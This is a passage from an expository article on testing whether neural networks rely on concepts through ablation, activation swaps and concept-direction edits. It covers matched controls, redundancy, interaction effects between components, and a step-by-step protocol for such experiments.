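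The control edit can be unnatural too. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, shuffled edits did 10.1 points of damage and the real edit only 1.4. Shuffling can move large values into entries that are normally small, so Kousar and Zia ran a second control that flipped the signs of randomly chosen entries and kept their sizes. In MambaVision, it gave almost the same result as shuffling. A single random draw can also mislead. In one Swin-T block, the real edit did 1.65 points more damage than the first shuffle, but only 0.32 points more than the average of ten shuffles.

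The experimenter can compare a concept cluster with *matched random clusters*. These should be in the same layer and at the same positions, have the same number of features, be active about as often, and contribute about as much to the activation. Matching only the number of features is not enough, because most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on a given input, and zeroing 50 random ones may change almost nothing.

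*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) rewrites CLIP's score for a class as a sum of contributions from 4,751 concepts, such as "brightly colored feathers". Removing the ten most influential concepts changed the prediction for 16.9% of 5,000 photographs, while removing ten random ones changed it for 1.4%. This control matched the number of concepts removed but not the size of their contributions.

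This gap confirms that the ranking picks out the concepts with the largest effect on the rewritten score. But removing the ten largest terms from a sum has to lower it more than removing ten random terms, and removing any other terms with the same total would lower it equally. Ozdemir and colleagues also removed the concepts from the rewritten score rather than from CLIP's own computation. The rewritten score is a good approximation of CLIP, giving the same top class for 92.9% of photographs, but the test adds little evidence that CLIP itself relies on those ten concepts.

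### An audit of attention heads

Matched controls cannot help if the code edits the wrong numbers. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error in existing code for zeroing single attention heads. An attention block places the outputs of its heads side by side, then mixes them by multiplying by a matrix. The faulty code zeroed a head-sized part of the mixed result.

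Suppose two heads output u and v, which are then mixed to give (u + v, u − v). Zeroing the first entry after the mixing gives (0, u − v), which still contains u. Zeroing u before the mixing gives (v, −v), which removes only the first head's output.

Huang applied both versions to each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. The model saw a sequence of four words followed by the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. The effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. The faulty version still produced a plausible ranking, so an experimenter could not have spotted the error from the results alone. Huang's code now tests that the edit changes only the requested entries and that the original output returns when the edit is switched off. Kousar and Zia similarly checked their code by running all of it without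 an edit, which left every prediction the same.

The choice of score can also hide an effect. GPT-2 Small was right on 99.5% of the copying examples and on none of the arithmetic questions that Huang used for comparison. Accuracy cannot fall below 0% (a *floor effect*), and near 100% it can stay high even when the model becomes much less confident (a *ceiling effect*). Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer to choose and test the heads.

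Choosing heads and testing them on the same examples would exaggerate their importance. Some of the 144 heads will look important partly by chance, and those heads are more likely to rank near the top. Huang picked the top five heads on 100 examples and tested them on another 100 *held-out* examples. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, making that word about a third less likely. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind reached 0.412.

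Testing many clusters creates a similar risk even without a ranking. Kousar and Zia compared real and shuffled edits in the 12 blocks of the smallest MambaVision model. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in five blocks, but only one difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of blocks.

An effect can also be real without being specific to the task. Intervening on Huang's five heads also lowered the log-probability of correct arithmetic answers, by about 0.27. The effects on copying and arithmetic differed by 0.139, and about 8% of random sets of heads showed a difference at least that large. In a repetition with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets showed one at least that large. The heads clearly matter more for copying than comparable heads do, but there is no good evidence in GPT-2 Small that they specialize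 in copying. A task the model could do would have been a better comparison than arithmetic.

### Two copies of the same cue

These controls mainly guard against seeing reliance where there is none. Redundancy causes the opposite error. Suppose the two-signal model stores its cue twice, as a₁ and a₂, which are always equal unless someone edits them. Its score is

c + 4 max(a₁, a₂) − 2.

Without an edit, this model makes the same predictions as before and scores 90%. The effect of an edit depends on whether it changes one copy or both:

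| Edit | Accuracy after editing one copy | Accuracy after editing both |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 90% | 50% |
| Mean replacement | 85% | 80% |
| Swap with a random donor | 70% | 50% |

Zeroing one copy changes nothing, not even the score, because the maximum takes its value from the other copy. A more sensitive measure would therefore not help. An experimenter who zeroed a₁ and a₂ in separate tests might conclude that the model does not rely on the cue, although it follows the cue on every example. A network can therefore rely on a concept even when an intervention has no effect.

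Swapping one copy reveals the reliance here because an inserted 1 overrides the 0 in the other copy. This would not work for every rule, so a more general remedy is a *joint edit*, which changes all the suspected copies in the same run. Here, editing both copies gives the same accuracies as editing the single cue in the original model.

MambaVision shows a similar pattern. Replacing all six attention blocks of the smallest model with their means caused a loss of 20.6 points, seven times the sum of the losses from replacing each block separately. Replacing all six Mamba blocks caused a loss of 3.9 points, 3.7 times the corresponding sum.

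Combining edits also increases general damage, so a joint edit needs a joint control. Kousar and Zia applied the same shuffle to the changes in every block of a stage, which kept the changes aligned across blocks. These control edits caused losses of 7.8 points for the attention blocks and 1.8 for the Mamba blocks, far less than the real edits did. What the attention blocks compute evidently matters, although edits to single blocks barely showed this. The evidence is weaker for pairs of blocks, because aligned shuffles caused almost the same extra loss as the real edits in three of the four pairs of attention blocks with the largest extra losses.

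A network can also compensate after an edit, when later layers respond to the missing information. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues studied this in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), using GPT-2 Small and the task of naming the person who receives an object. Some of the model's attention heads, known as name movers, copy the right name to the output, and others serve as backups. To disable a head, the researchers replaced its output with its output on a sentence in which no name was repeated.

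Disabling one of the backup heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.05 while the name movers were working, and by 0.31 after Vaidvanathan and colleagues disabled the name movers. Another backup head normally lowered the preference for the right name but raised it once the name movers were disabled. To test whether later heads are compensating for an edit, an experimenter can repeat the edit while holding those heads at their values from the unedited run.

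Editing more components at once does not always have a larger effect. Disabling the 26 heads that earlier researchers had identified as the circuit for this task lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75, but disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. With the circuit disabled, the remaining heads pushed the model towards the wrong name, so disabling them too restored a little of that preference.

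Testing every combination is rarely feasible, because twelve blocks form only 66 pairs but 4,095 groups of any size. A practical approach is to combine clusters that have similar content or respond to the same examples, and to choose the groups before seeing the results.

Shortcuts may also be spread across layers. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, divided networks into six blocks and trained some blocks on data with a shortcut and the others on data without it. No single block accounted for the whole shortcut in their tests on three image datasets and four network architectures.

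In one experiment, a small digit in the corner of each photograph indicated its class. A vision transformer trained without this cue had an error rate of 3.4% on test images with random digits, and training with the cue raised it to 17.5%. Replacing one of the cue-trained network's six blocks with the corresponding block from the network trained without the cue removed up to 49% of the extra errors, depending on the block, and the six shares add up to 151%. Putting a single block from the cue-trained network into the other network brought back at most 1% of the extra errors, and these six shares add up to about 3%. The blocks' contributions evidently depend on one another, so their separate effects do not add up to the total.

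Early blocks generally contributed most to encoding the cue, and the last layer contributed most to neglecting the intended features. Because Tsoy and Konstantinov retrained the networks, their results concern how layers learn a shortcut together, not how a trained network uses it. Even if every layer passes the cue on to the next, an edit at one layer can still block the cue, as long as the edit captures all of it and no connection bypasses that layer.

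### Clusters that mix concepts

A cluster may also contain more than the concept it is named after. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) computed a direction for neckties from the portraits in CelebA. When they added it to the activations of a model that generates faces, the people in the images gained moustaches and glasses as well as neckties.

For a test with a known shortcut, they trained a network to recognise blond hair. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They then added a white box to half of the timestamped photographs and 10% of the rest. Their standard method for finding a concept's direction amounts to subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it.

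It is easy to work out what such a direction contains. Suppose that the timestamp changes the activation by t, the box by b and blond hair by h, and that these changes simply add up. If both classes were equally common, 99% of photographs with a timestamp would show blond hair, compared with 38% of those without. The difference between the averages would be about

t + 0.4b + 0.6h.

Subtracting this direction therefore removes some of the box along with the timestamp, and some of the blond hair that the network is supposed to recognise.

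Erogullari and colleagues observed this kind of damage in a network that used timestamps as a shortcut. The original network did poorly when every test image had a timestamp, which confirmed the shortcut. Removing the standard timestamp direction helped slightly on these images but substantially lowered accuracy on images without timestamps or boxes. Those images had no timestamps, so the drop must have come from removing something else in the direction. Any auditor can check for this damage by applying the edit to inputs that lack the concept.

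To separate the concepts, Erogullari and colleagues adjusted all the directions together and penalised pairs that were not at right angles:

L = L_fit + α‖CCᵀ − I‖².

Here L_fit measures how well the directions fit the concept labels, each row of C is a direction of length 1, and CCᵀ contains the cosine similarities between the directions. The penalty is zero when the directions are all at right angles to each other. Removing the adjusted timestamp direction gave good accuracy on both sets of test images.

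However, concept directions should not always be perpendicular. The directions for water and feathers in the four-patch example, (5, 2) and (1, 5), are about 57 degrees apart, so making them perpendicular would misrepresent at least one. Erogullari and colleagues also found that, if α was too large, the directions no longer separated images with a concept from those without it. Another solution is to compare only photographs that have the same hair colour and either all have the box or all lack it. The difference is then t alone, but the method requires labels for the other concepts and enough examples of the rare combinations.

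### Effects that depend on the rest of the network

Even a cluster that contains a single concept may not have a single effect. Its effect can depend on what the rest of the network is doing. To see how, take the model with two copies of the cue, and let both copies be 1 in the recipient and 0 in the donor. The cluster under test is the first copy. There are four possible runs:

| Source of the first copy | Source of the second copy | Cue's contribution to the score |
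|---|---|---|
| recipient | recipient | 4 |
| donor | recipient | 4 |
| recipient | donor | 4 |
| donor | donor | 0 |

Putting the donor's copy into the recipient changes the score by 4 − 4 = 0. Putting the recipient's copy into the donor changes it by 4 − 0 = 4. Both experiments test the same cluster with the same pair of inputs, but the first suggests no reliance and the second suggests complete reliance.

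Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive the relation between these results. Let Y(R, M) be the output when the rest of the network comes from input R and the cluster comes from input M. With r for the recipient and d for the donor, the effect of the usual swap is

E = Y(r, r) − Y(r, d),

and the effect of the reverse swap is

P = Y(d, r) − Y(d, d).

Subtracting one from the other gives

E − P = Y(r, r) − Y(r, d) − Y(d, r) + Y(d, d) = I,

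so E = P + I. The term I is the *interaction* between the cluster and the rest of the network. In the example, E is 0, P is 4 and I is −4. If the model used the smaller of the two copies instead of the larger, E would be 4, P would be 0 and I would be +4.

Both patterns occur in GPT-2 Small. For one name-mover head, P was 2.575 and I was −2.281, so the usual swap showed an effect of only 0.294. This head ranked first of all 144 by P but 12th by E. Heads that detect a repeated name had P close to zero, and their effect came almost entirely from the interaction, because later heads have to use what they detect. Ranking by E therefore misses some backup heads, and ranking by P misses heads that work only together with others. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call P the "pure" effect, but it also depends on the state of the rest of the network, which here is the state produced by the donor.

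The interaction is zero if the output is just the sum of an effect of the cluster and an effect of everything else, as is true of the score in the original two-signal model. For a smooth output, its size is at most

‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · κ,

where δ_M is the difference between recipient and donor in the cluster's output, δ_B is the difference in the information that bypasses the cluster, and κ measures how sharply the later layers' response can curve between the four runs. Choosing a donor similar to the recipient makes both differences small. When the two sentences differed in a single word, the rankings of heads by E and by P had a correlation of 0.996. When the donor sentence had three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 Medium.

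A similar donor can also hide a concept that both inputs share. When the donor sentence differed only in having the two names exchanged, it still contained a repeated name, and four heads that help to detect repetition dropped out of the top 26. One of them had ranked second with the other kind of donor. Running the swap in both directions and reporting both effects is more informative than choosing donors that make the difference disappear.

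Joint edits involve interactions between clusters as well. For clusters A and B,

E(A and B) = E(A) + E(B) + X(A, B),

where X is whatever the separate effects do not explain. If E is the loss of accuracy from zeroing the two copies of the cue, the equation is 40 = 0 + 0 + 40, so the whole effect is interaction. With ten clusters, there are 1,013 possible interaction terms, which is why separate scores can be a poor guide to the effect of a group.

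### How far the conclusion reaches

Even with all these controls, an edit supports a narrower claim than researchers often make. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers should state their *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which a result supports a causal claim. A swap may have a large effect through a dormant or parallel pathway. If scaling a learned feature changes the network's behavior, the feature matters, but another set of features might describe the activation equally well. High interchange intervention accuracy may result from a flexible search, and zeroing a component may have no effect because the concept is spread over many components.

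Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found none with a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. They chose the papers deliberately, so the result does not show how common the omission is. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section like this is unlikely to appear. The argument does not depend on these counts, because an unstated assumption can be wrong whether or not other papers also omit it.

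Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Position*, discuss which claims an intervention can support. If an edit makes a language model refuse requests, this shows that editing the activation at that point changes refusals under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the edited part is the model's only refusal mechanism, that the edit will work against new kinds of attack, or that the part is necessary. In the model with two copies of the cue, for example, setting one copy to 1 is enough to change a prediction, but removing one copy changes nothing.

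Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. They found that readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. They judged the claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which authors use in different ways, and acknowledge that some of the mismatch may be due to convention.

Neural networks are unusually good subjects for causal experiments. An experimenter can run the same network on the same input with and without an edit, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient with and without a treatment at the same time. The claim that a particular edit changed a particular prediction therefore needs few assumptions. The experimenter needs more assumptions to claim that the edit removed the background, or that it would have the same effect elsewhere.

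A more pragmatic defence is that an edit can be useful even if nobody knows exactly what it removed. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view in which researchers judge a method by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. By that standard, an edit that makes a bird classifier more accurate on unusual backgrounds is an improvement, whatever the edited directions represent. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one dataset reliably predicts success on another only if it rules out explanations that would fail on the second.

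On clean photographs, real edits to three early Mamba blocks in MambaVision did no significantly greater damage than shuffled edits. On photographs with added noise, Kousar and Zia found that the real edits did up to 4.1 points more damage. An experimenter who had tested only clean images would have drawn the wrong conclusion about noisy ones. The pragmatic defence is therefore strongest when the test data closely resemble the data people will use the model on.

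### A protocol for testing reliance

Many of these errors become more likely if the experimenter chooses among clusters, layers and scores after seeing which combination gives the clearest result. It is safer to make the main choices beforehand, in this order:

1. Fix the cluster. Find it on one part of the data, check which other concepts it may contain, and keep the rest of the data for the test.
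2. Fix the edit, including the layer, the positions and the value to insert. Check that the code changes only the intended numbers and that a scaling factor of 1 leaves the output unchanged.
3. Fix the rule for choosing donors, or the reference dataset for a mean. Use data of the same kind as the test inputs. When Kousar and Zia tested larger images, means from the original image size hid a difference of 0.23 points between real and shuffled edits.
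4. Fix the metric. Combine accuracy by group with a continuous score, look for floor and ceiling effects, and decide how small a change will count as negligible.
5. Fix the controls. These should include several matched random clusters, inputs without the concept, and joint edits of clusters that may contain copies of it, each with a matched joint control.
6. Run the planned edits on the held-out data, with swaps in both directions, and correct for the number of clusters tested.
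7. Report every planned result, including those that show no effect, together with the assumptions behind the conclusion and the kind of data to which it applies.
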